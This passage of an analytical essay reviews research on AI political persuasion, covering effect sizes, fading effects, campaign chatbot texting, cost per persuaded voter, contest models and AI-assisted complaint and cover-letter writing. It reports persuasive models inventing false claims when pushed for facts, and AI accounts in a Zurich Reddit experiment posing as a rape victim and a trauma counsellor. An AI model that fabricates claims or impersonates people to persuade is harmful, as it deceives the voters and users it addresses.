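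Personalisation had the smallest effect, although many people have worried that AI would study each voter and find the argument that fits. Telling the model about the listener's views, age, gender and politics added no more than 1 point in any version of the experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A campaign without a database of voters' personal details therefore loses little persuasive power in the conversation, though it may still need the database to find the voters.

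### Listeners could not tell which claims were false

The techniques that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the *Levers* experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. According to Waldron, David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, suspects that a model prompted for ever more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

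The researchers also estimated the effect of an AI with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion. It would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Persuasion doesn't seem to depend on lying. One model, when told to use made-up information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the later experiments against human experts, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Accuracy mattered little because listeners couldn't tell when it was missing. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard more false claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more true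 ones.

So inaccurate claims don't make a persuader less convincing, at least within a quarter of an hour. Accurate claims persuade just as well, but an honest persuader may run out of them sooner than a rival that invents some. If listeners can't reward accuracy, it depends on the people who build the model and write its instructions. They can improve it, since the persuasive models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested varied widely, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less. Newer models aren't always more accurate. In one of the *Levers* experiments, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

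### Candidates and campaign ads

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

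In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron notes that the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of ads that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The effects were larger in both Canada and Poland, where people who talked to chatbots for opposing candidates ended up about 10 points apart, compared with 2.9 points in the United States. Each chatbot accounts for only part of these gaps, because the two pulled in opposite directions. In Canada, people were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Mark Carney after talking to the chatbot supporting him than after talking to the one supporting his opponent.

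The largest effect came on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, the question voters had probably thought about least. Among 193 people without strong views on the measure, chatbots arguing for and against it produced a gap of almost 23 points. Campaign ads, too, work best in contests where voters know little.

Lin and colleagues also tested how much facts matter by forbidding some chatbots to use them. The gap between the two sides shrank from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned the rule at random, but a model that has to avoid facts may also write worse in other ways. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other side.

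*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare an AI conversation directly with a real campaign ad. Both concerned a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. An ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people supporting the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3.

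They also had chatbots argue against a higher minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the ad on that subject with a blank page, so they estimated the ad's effect from an earlier experiment of their own, adjusting for differences between the participants. On that basis, the ad moved 5.9% of people and the AI 13.6%. These figures count people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. The conversations also took far longer than the ads, so the ad may have persuaded more people per minute of voters' time.

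### Differences between suppliers' models

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues compared four suppliers' leading models on the same two issues. Each model received either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction to use facts that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments. The table gives the increase in the percentage of people who took the model's side:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
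|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Averaged over both instructions, Claude was the most persuasive at 18.7 and Grok the least at 11.8. Claude had also ranked first and Grok last on average in an experiment that August with slightly older models. All the models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, except once, when Claude declined and set out both sides instead.

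How a model is instructed could matter more than which company supplies it. GPT-5 did as well as Claude at its best when given a plain instruction, but lost nearly half its effect when told to use facts. An older GPT model had shown a similar but smaller drop in August. When the researchers rated the conversations for different techniques, suggesting something concrete for the listener to do had the strongest association with changed opinions, while citing sources and numbers had none. This fits poorly with the claim-density explanation, although the researchers rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. Using many facts clearly helps some models, but not all.

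The ranking of suppliers also changes from one study to the next. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no clear difference between models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Why earlier studies found no difference

Until recently, the usual finding was that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09. An older review by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments and also found no difference in effects on attitudes or behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

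The meta-analysis appeared in December 2025, but its search for studies ended in May. Of its 12 comparisons between AI and humans, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old models even then. Seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Two of those seven came from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), in which people read short AI-written arguments on policies such as a carbon tax.

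AI's speed matters little in a single message, since a human writer can spend hours on 200 words. In the *Levers* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues, however, found no clear benefit from interaction.

The models improved as well. In an earlier experiment, Chen, Kalla and others had found an older Claude model no more persuasive than campaign ads. When they repeated nearly the same test with the models of August 2025, the AI was clearly more persuasive than the ads. By then, researchers had also learned how to instruct the models. All these changes favoured the AI, but they came at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

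### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the three policy experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

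After one month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the *Levers* experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reported that roughly a third remained in the American election experiment, also after one month. The studies used different models and topics, so their results don't form a single curve of decline, but most of the effect seems to be gone within weeks.

The remaining effect is small but hard to dismiss. People who had only pretended to agree in order to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep pretending for half a year. The effect of 1.9 points after several months is also larger than the average presidential ad's effect on the day people saw it, although opinions about policies are easier to change than opinions about presidential candidates.

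Because the effect fades, a conversation in the week before a vote could have several times as much effect on how someone votes as the same conversation months earlier. A campaign that started early would have to talk to the same people again, and researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations add to the effect or only restore it.

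## From one conversation to an election: reach, attention and cost

A conversation with an AI can shift someone's opinion by about 13 points, but it affects an election only if many voters have one. Researchers get around this by paying people to take part. A campaign has to find voters, get them to answer, keep them talking and hope that the effect lasts until they vote. Its influence is the product of four terms:

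*influence = people contacted × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts*

AI mainly increases the third term and lowers the cost of the first. A campaign that invites a million people to text back needs somebody to answer them. A language model can do this for a few cents a conversation, so the campaign can afford to contact far more people. AI does much less for the second term, because most voters decide whether to answer before the AI has written anything. As for the fourth term, most of the AI's effect in the experiments had faded after some months, and so had most of the human persuaders' effect.

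### A worked example

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters. One campaign using AI chatbots told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more (cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). At those rates, 1,700 people would reply and 170 to 340 would stay. If the AI shifts those who stay by 13.9 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured at full speed, and each point counts as one vote per hundred people, the campaign would win 24 to 47 votes. If the election is months away and only 1.9 points remain, it would win 3 to 6.

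The example makes three doubtful assumptions. It treats points on an opinion scale as votes, which is especially generous in a contest between candidates, where Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by only 3.9 points. It also assumes that people who reply to a campaign's text are as persuadable as paid participants, although many may already support the candidate. But it counts only people who stayed for an hour, and the conversations in the experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so some of the other repliers probably talked for long enough to change their minds.

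The table starts from the middle of the range, where 15% of people who reply stay, and changes one number at a time. The reply rates of 0.9% and 10% come from other users of AI texting in 2026.

| Change to the example | Votes won |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| 0.9% of voters reply | 19 |
| 10% of voters reply | 209 |
| Everyone who replies has a full conversation | 236 |
| Effect of 9.9 points, the best human persuader's | 25 |
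| Effect of 3.9 points, as for likely Trump voters | 10 |
| Effect of 1.9 points, as after several months | 5 |

The terms multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but some can grow much more than others. Replacing the AI with the best human persuader in the experiments would lose the campaign 10 votes. If everyone who replies had a full conversation, the campaign would gain 200. The reply rate can grow the most, because more than 98 in 100 voters never answer. If all 100,000 voters had the conversation, the campaign would win 13,900 votes.

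### What campaigns did with AI texting in 2026

A human almost always writes the first message and the AI takes over when the voter replies, according to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos, one of the firms selling this service, uses the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, and voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign.

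Nobody knows how many campaigns used AI texting, partly because the firms' clients prefer not to advertise it. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026. Some users were reluctant, including Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to let residents block new data centres, but his campaign used the chatbots as another way to listen to voters.

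One of the larger efforts took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texting more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won by too wide a margin for the chatbot to have decided the result.

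People working for campaigns can still match those numbers. Before the state's previous Supreme Court election, one small party's canvassers and callers had more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations with voters, according to the Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025). That is over twice the number of replies Defend Our Courts received, although a doorstep conversation may last a minute and a reply may be a single word.

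The firms' own figures are higher but harder to interpret. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm counted only longer exchanges as conversations, or if it got the higher reply rate by pestering each voter with several texts.

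Campaigns had already struggled to get people's attention by phone. In 2024, a company called Civox made hundreds of thousands of automated calls for about a dozen campaigns. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) reports that fewer than one in ten people picked up, whether the caller was an AI or a recorded human. Most of those who answered one campaign's AI calls hung up within seconds.

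Cheap texting may make voters less likely to reply. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that campaign texts worked until campaigns overused them. One voter in Cleveland was getting up to five a day. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that Convos hopes to do better by asking short, open-ended questions instead of sending what its co-founder calls a "big block of information followed by a link". That may help the first campaign to try it, but if every campaign does it, voters are likely to ignore these questions too.

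### What a persuaded voter costs

Attention also accounts for most of the cost of AI persuasion. The most careful estimate comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two experiments comparing the effects of chatbots and videos on people who had agreed to take part.

In the first experiment, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, or discussed the proposal with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no difference. The second experiment, with 5,267 participants, covered three policies and used a newer Claude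 model and real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better than the ads.

The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside the experiments. They bought ads from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first offering no reward and then offering $1 for talking to the chatbot. They also calculated the cost of recruiting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. To get the cost per persuaded voter, they divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05, the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks.

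| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The AI itself cost only about 5 cents per conversation. In the first row, the other $3.63 went on ads.

Chen and colleagues based their estimate for ordinary campaigning on YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, which cost $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. People watch an ad less attentively at home than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of its effect would survive. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose 1%, which reduced the 5-point effect to 0.05 points. An ad would then persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

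They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect, and they acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. If 14% of an ad's effect survives, which is the experts' median guess, an ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. Ads are cheaper than even the Prolific conversations if slightly more than 2% survives. Someone who writes back to a chatbot is at least giving it some attention, so the chatbot's effect deserves a smaller reduction than the ad's. But the chatbot's lower cost depends on the most pessimistic of 12 guesses about ads.

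*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75, and Simon cites it in arguing that persuasion is now, in theory, "dirt cheap". The calculation doesn't really support that claim. Better models would lower the cost somewhat. In the later test by Chen and colleagues, an AI conversation about the same college fees had one and a half times the effect of an ad. If that advantage lasted, AI persuasion would cost a third less, between $32 and $49 per voter, which is still several times $7.

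AI conversations are also hard to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes nationwide. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption, or nearly 300,000 under the experts' median estimate.

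### Whether laboratory effects carry into the world

Sceptics of AI persuasion start from this problem of attention. Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing an existing view is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments may not hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trusted source. Outside the laboratory, canvassers have little time to get someone's attention.

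The reply rates support the point about attention, which concerns the share of voters who engage. There is less evidence for the point about weakly held views, which concerns the effect on those who do engage. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, they found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta, but they didn't measure how far the Meta users changed their minds.

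Tadepalli also argues from the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-made advertising and lost badly. If AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Javaid (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the ads in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

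The results make it unlikely that AI-made ads had a large effect, although nobody can know how Republicans would have done without them. We can learn very little from the results about AI conversations, because the $187 million that campaigns spent on AI-made ads didn't pay for any. Parsi's campaign and Defend Our Courts, which did use chatbots, were both on the Democratic side, so a Republican defeat isn't evidence that their chatbots failed.

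Even a very persuasive chatbot would have had too small an effect to see in the results. If the AI in Wisconsin was as persuasive as the one in the laboratory, and 15% of the 10,000 people who replied had a full conversation, it would have won about 210 votes after texting 1.1 million people. Polls that miss by four points can't detect so small a change. The midterms are good evidence that AI conversations changed few votes in 2026, but they can't show whether the chatbots argued badly or hardly anyone talked to them.

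An ordinary field experiment would also have trouble detecting the effect. In the worked example, texting 100,000 people wins 35 votes, an effect of 0.035 percentage points averaged over everyone contacted. As a rule of thumb, detecting a half-point effect takes 160,000 people per group, so detecting this one would take more than 30 million per group. A campaign could use a much smaller sample if it waited until voters replied, randomly assigned some to the persuasive chatbot and others to a neutral one, and surveyed both groups afterwards. If the laboratory effect of 13.9 points held up, about 200 people per group would be enough.

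The most interesting evidence from outside the laboratory is an experiment, described by Linch, in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of ordinary users. OpenAI's model had beaten about 78% in the company's own tests, where contractors rated written arguments of the same kind. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim in one case and a trauma counsellor in another. Linch thinks this makes the study more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too.

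However, people on that forum had asked for counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention. The experiment suggests that AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory when people want to hear an argument, but it doesn't show that AI can persuade people who don't want to hear one.

Foreign propaganda made with AI can still fail to find an audience. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns using ChatGPT covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

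Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and concludes that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory. That seems right if persuasion includes getting an audience. But it goes too far as a claim about what happens once a conversation begins, because the low reply rates would explain the lack of visible effects even if the AI argued as well as it does in the laboratory.

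### Who already has voters' attention

If many campaigns can buy a persuasive AI for 5 cents a conversation, it gives none of them much advantage over the others. The advantage goes to those who can get voters to start talking to the AI, and to the companies that sell access to voters. Campaigns bid against one another to reach the same people, which raises the price. According to Google's data, YouTube ads of this kind cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, but campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that the real price in the 2024 elections was closer to $50.

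A contact list matters for the same reason. At the rate in the worked example, a party with a million phone numbers can expect about 17,000 replies. Ruth, the opponent of the new road who had only 60 numbers, could expect one. But her neighbours know her, so half of them might answer. That would give her 30 conversations, as many as a stranger would get from about 1,800 numbers. Familiarity gives small local campaigns an advantage, but only with people who already know them.

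Large campaigns can also use one election to prepare for the next. Texting voters with AI produces a record of what they care about, and *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered in this election cycle will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Personal information added little to the AI's persuasiveness in the experiments, but a campaign that knows who answered last time has an advantage over a newcomer because it can contact those people first.

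Josh Justice, who runs a texting company, told NPR that on social media the platform owns the relationship between candidates and voters. Campaigns like texting partly because it bypasses the platforms. But voters who ignore campaign texts may still ask a chatbot about the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is roughly 20 million people, about 2,000 times as many as replied to the chatbot in Wisconsin. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, rather than advice on how to vote.

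Campaigns have started trying to influence those answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines's team built a system to do this, so the claim may be optimistic. Candidates can change what they publish about themselves, but the companies that run the chatbots control how the models use it. Those companies also don't have to text anyone to start the conversation.

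## When AI narrows the gap between persuaders and when it widens it

AI can narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak persuaders. It can narrow the gap by substituting for skill. Someone who writes badly or can't afford a consultant can now get a competent draft in seconds, and this helps the least skilled people most. But AI can also let money buy more persuasion, which favors the richer side. If a conversation costs $1 instead of $10, each dollar buys ten times as many conversations, so the side with the most money gains the most. Usually both effects occur, and a simple economic model helps determine which is larger.

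### The contest formula

Economists often analyse rivalry with a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work of 1980. If A and B put persuasive efforts *a* and *b* into a contest, then

*A's share of success = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)*

Success can mean the undecided voters a side wins over or its chance of winning outright. Effort here means the number of conversations a side holds, adjusted for how persuasive each one is.

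The exponent *r* measures how strongly success responds to effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) treats it as an elasticity: raising *a* by 1% raises aʳ by about *r*%. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts this lottery with contests that the side with more effort always wins. The formula approaches that second kind of contest as *r* becomes very large. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if *r* is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1. A side with a tenth of its rival's effort gets 24% of the success when *r* is ½, 9% when *r* is 1 and 1% when *r* is 2.

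The right value of *r* depends on the contest. If people soon tire of the same message, *r* is probably below 1. If success means winning a close election, *r* may be well above 1, because a small lead in votes wins the whole office.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, showed that formulas of this type can follow from the way an audience weighs evidence. In their model, the audience's choice depends on the resources each side spends, the truth, and the audience's biases. The simple version above leaves out truth and bias, so it fits two sides with equally good cases and an unbiased audience.

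### A movement against a lobby

In a hypothetical contest, a movement has $100,000 and 10,000 hours of volunteers' time, and a lobby has $1 million and no volunteers. Each canvasser, paid or volunteer, holds four conversations an hour. Hired canvassers cost $40 an hour, or $10 a conversation. The movement's volunteers can hold 40,000 conversations, and it can buy another 10,000. The lobby can buy 100,000. If *r* is 1, the movement's share of success is one third.

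Then both sides get access to AI conversations at $1 each. The movement buys 100,000 and keeps its volunteers, for a total of 140,000. The lobby buys a million. The movement now talks to nearly three times as many people as before, but its share of all conversations falls to about 12%.

The table repeats the calculation for other prices and values of *r*. The $3 price is close to what Chen and colleagues paid per conversation, including the cost of finding people, and the 5-cent price is what they paid for the AI alone.

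| Price of a conversation | Movement's conversations | Lobby's conversations | Share if *r* = ½ | Share if *r* = 1 | Share if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (hired canvassers) | 50,000 | 100,000 | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| $3 | 73,000 | 333,000 | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| $1 | 140,000 | 1,000,000 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 5 cents | 2,040,000 | 20,000,000 | 24% | 9% | 1% |

The movement loses ground because AI makes its volunteers' time less valuable. When a conversation cost $10, the volunteers' work was worth $400,000, giving the movement the equivalent of $500,000 against the lobby's $1 million. At $1 a conversation, the same work is worth $40,000. As the price approaches zero, so does the value of that work, and the movement's share (if *r* is 1) approaches 9%, its share of the money.

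The movement's share falls slightly further if AI is more persuasive than the volunteers. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people had a little over a third of the AI's effect, and at that rate the movement's share would be about 10%. However, the formula counts all conversations equally, which undervalues volunteers whose neighbours would ignore a stranger's text.

### When the weaker side gains

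The lobby can only use a million conversations if enough people will talk to it. Suppose only 100,000 people are willing to discuss the issue, and each will talk to each side once. With human canvassers, the lobby reaches all of them and the movement reaches half. With AI at $1 per conversation, both sides reach everyone, and the movement's share of conversations rises from a third to a half even though the lobby still has ten times as much money.

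With these numbers, AI helps the movement when the audience is between 50,000 and 280,000 people. Below that range, both sides could already reach everyone without AI, and above it, the lobby's extra conversations outweigh the movement's gain. Few people reply to campaigns, so the audience willing to talk may be small even in a large electorate.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) raises the possibility that AI messages on the two sides of an argument would cancel out. That can happen when both sides have reached everyone they can. But the lobby in this example would still have $900,000 to spend on television or on a second round of conversations.

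AI can also help the weaker side if its problem was a lack of skill. Suppose both sides use human canvassers again, and the lobby pays $200,000 for an adviser whose scripts make each conversation twice as persuasive. (In the experiments, elite debaters had not quite twice the effect of ordinary people.) The lobby can now afford only 80,000 conversations, but they have the effect of 160,000. The movement can't afford the adviser, so its share falls to 24%. If an AI model then gives both sides equally good scripts for almost nothing, the movement's share goes back up to a third.

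Both changes fit into one expression:

*A's share ÷ B's share = (A's skill ÷ B's skill × A's conversations ÷ B's conversations)ʳ*

AI moves the skill ratio towards 1, which helps the less skilled side, but it also moves the ratio of conversations towards the ratio of the two budgets, which helps the richer side. If the movement gets the AI scripts but the price of a conversation also falls to $1, its share is 12%, half what it was when only the lobby could afford an adviser. The free advice doubles the movement's skill relative to the lobby's, but the lower price cuts its relative number of conversations by more than three quarters.

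AI should make persuasion more equal where each person makes one case to one audience, as in a complaint, a job application or a lawsuit, and less equal where the winner is whoever talks to the most people. On politics, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns, and that some of its largest effects will come from helping actors who have little capacity to produce and monitor content.

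### Complaints to financial companies

The best evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to companies and requires a response. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to 2024 through a program that detects AI writing. The share very likely written with AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% by March 2024. Companies gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3% of the complaints very likely written with AI and 39.9% of those people had probably written themselves.

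People who use AI may differ in other ways from people who don't, so this gap could be misleading. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used two facts about each complainant's zip code from before ChatGPT existed: how many households had internet access, and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If neither affects a company's decision in any other way, any link between them and relief must come from AI use. Under that assumption, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

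The same analysis suggested that the people most likely to use AI would have had the least success without it. These results depend on the assumption about zip codes, which nobody can fully test. But when the researchers checked 625,000 complaints from before ChatGPT, neither fact predicted who got relief.

They also ran experiments in which people played complaint handlers and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Editing raised the average rating by about 0.3 points, both among ordinary participants and among people who had worked in finance. When the edited and original complaints were equally long, the gain was about 0.2. AI made these complaints more persuasive without adding claims, whereas in the political conversations it persuaded by making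 many claims.

People who complain to a company mostly don't compete with each other. One customer's refund doesn't reduce another's unless the company has a fixed budget for refunds, so everyone can benefit from a tool that helps them complain. Their opponent is the company, and Shin and colleagues expect companies to adapt as letters written with AI become common. They warn that a company that gave such letters less weight would mostly hurt the people who needed the help.

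Companies could also let AI decide the complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested three AI systems on complaints rewritten in 36 styles to vary the writer's apparent age, education and wealth. Two of the three systems did the rewriting. The older, college-educated and wealthier styles won money slightly more often, but no gap was larger than half a percentage point. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the facts. If polish sways human handlers but barely affects AI decisions, the advantage of a well-written complaint may shrink. The AI decisions were somewhat erratic, though, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

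### Who uses AI to write

AI can't narrow a gap if only people who already write well use it. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated from data up to September 2024 that about 18% of the text in financial complaints came from AI. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%), whereas new technology has usually spread from the educated to everyone else.

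AI use varied more with place than with education. AI accounted for 18.2% of complaint text in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere, so rural complainants were getting less of whatever help it gave. These figures describe areas rather than individuals, so the people using AI in a less educated area may be its graduates.

Organisations were adopting AI too. AI wrote about 24% of the text on one press-release service, a higher share than in the complaints. Among small companies, those founded since 2015 used AI for 10% to 15% of the text in some kinds of job advertisement, while those founded before 1980 generally used it for less than 5%. A new firm without a communications department has more to gain from a writing tool, as does a complainant without a lawyer.

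### Cover letters that stopped meaning anything

Making everyone a good writer can also do harm. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024, using a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid $30 to $250.

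Employers had good reason to care about tailored letters. These took time to write, and workers who spent more time on them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The letter was useful as what economists call a signal, because careless applicants wouldn't bother to write a good one. In April 2023, the site introduced a button that wrote a tailored letter automatically. Among letters written with the tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. By the spring of 2024, a tailored letter was worth only about as much as a $15 price cut. The average job also drew 63 applications, up from 29.

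Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses when letters carry no information by modeling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the letters. In this simulation of an extreme case, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. The real change was smaller. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by about half after the button appeared, but they detected no change in overall hiring or wages over the following months.

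Cui and colleagues also show that AI replaced writing skill, as workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool. Those who had written well still had some advantage, because they spent longer editing the AI's drafts, and longer editing was associated with more job offers. But employers gave more weight to reputation scores, which reflect past jobs on the site. The link between a worker's score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger. Newcomers have no past jobs to show, so the tool may have made it harder for capable ones to get started, even as it made writing more equal.

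AI affected cover letters and complaints differently because their readers used good writing for different purposes. Complaint handlers are supposed to judge the facts, so fluent writers already had an unfair advantage before AI. Employers, by contrast, used cover letters to judge who would put effort into the job.

Political messages can also signal how much people care. A legislator who received 500 individually written letters could once infer that 500 people cared enough to write them. Once one organisation can produce 500 letters like these in a minute, the legislator has less reason to take any of them seriously. This would hurt groups that have many committed supporters and little money, just as cheap conversations hurt the movement with 10,000 volunteer hours.

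### Better and worse bargaining agents

When people have AI act for them, as they increasingly do, the quality of the model can matter more than the user's skill. *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 Anthropic employees, who had Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, and each agent had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in writing without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals the employees actually carried out.

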